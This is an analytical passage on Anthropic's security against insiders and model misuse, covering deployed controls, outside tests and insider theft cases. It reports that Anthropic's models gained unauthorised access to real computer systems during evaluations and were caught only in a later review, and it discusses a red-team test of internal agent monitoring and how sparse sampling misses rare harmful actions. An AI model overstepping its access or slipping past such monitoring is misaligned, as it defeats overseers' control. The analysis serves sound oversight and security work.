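Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company was also considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development. The study was not one of the two projects it announced in April. Judging by the table, confidential computing would limit host root and hypervisor operators more than almost any other control, so the results of such a study would also be useful to other labs.

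### Company claims and outside tests

| Measure | Status | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval for access to weights | Deployed | Anthropic's description |
| Program allowlisting | Deployed on employee devices | Anthropic's description |
| Outbound bandwidth limits | Deployed, rate unpublished | Anthropic's description |
| Monitoring of internal AI use | Deployed, with gaps | Anthropic's figures and a test by a METR employee |
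| Inference in isolated environments | Prototype, with deployment planned | Anthropic's description |
| Central records of AI development | Due January 2027 | A stated goal |
| Data-centre and platform security improvements | Due July 2027 | A stated goal |

Anthropic uses outside auditors and penetration testers. It has certificates for several general security standards, and in 2025 it said that auditors' suggestions had improved its early ASL-3 design. These certificates show that a company has a functioning security programme, but not whether anyone tried to copy a planted weight file with a real administrator's credentials, which is the test a customer or government would most want to see.

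The most relevant published test concerns monitoring. ai.rud.is reports that an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. The employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A test that finds problems is more informative than a certificate because it shows that the reviewer had enough access to find them.

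The figures also show how little of some traffic the monitoring covers. For one category of internal requests in which models use tools, Anthropic examines 0.2%. If it picks requests independently, there is only an 18% chance that it examines even one of 100 harmful requests:

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

This is adequate for measuring how often a common problem occurs, but it is a poor way to catch a single administrator or agent doing something rare.

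METR has also reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, using an unredacted version that Anthropic supplied. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the evidence was generally clear but that more analysis would help in places. The review dealt with misbehaviour by AI models, so it gives little assurance about human administrators.

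In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, gained the authority to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi notes that the trust had not requested one for the August edition and thinks it should next time. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour in its logs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. According to thezvi, the company discovered them only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

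Redactions make outside review more important. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold weaknesses that would help an attacker, but it shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, so an insider can still read the redacted details. An independent reviewer with the full text could at least confirm whether the six redacted caveats leave host root unrestricted.

Other companies' disclosures cover different parts of the problem. Google describes how it checks jobs on Borg in much more detail than Anthropic describes any single control, but it doesn't say which controls cover its machine-learning research. OpenAI helped release Shirudo, but that doesn't show that it uses the tool on the hosts that contain its own weights. Apple provides the strongest evidence for the part of its service that outsiders can inspect, because they can check Private Cloud Compute's software log themselves.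 None of these disclosures includes a public test of all five roles against the weights of a frontier model.

### Theft that never touches the host

In the best-known insider case at an AI developer, Google software engineer Linwei Ding used the access to confidential documents about AI data centres that his job gave him, not root access. According to the US indictment of 2024, he spent about a year from May 2022 copying text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. The material covered chips and the software that runs large clusters, and the charges did not concern model weights. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

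Verified boot, kernel restrictions and attested keys on Google's servers would not have stopped him, because he had permission to read the documents and did so on a laptop. Program allowlisting on that laptop would probably have failed too, since a company would likely approve an ordinary application like Notes. A few hundred documents would not trigger a bandwidth limit designed for terabytes of weights.

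More useful controls would have limited which design documents each engineer could open and raised an alarm when an employee repeatedly uploaded files to a personal account. If a company protects its weights but leaves its training methods in shared documents, a thief may take the methods instead, although using them would still require a great deal of computing power.

People can also gain unauthorized access to a model without reaching its weights. ai.rud.is reports that in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's API. The key let them use models including the restricted Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it and reported that nobody had reached the weights. Host controls would have accepted all their requests as legitimate,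 because the key was valid and the model was running on approved software.
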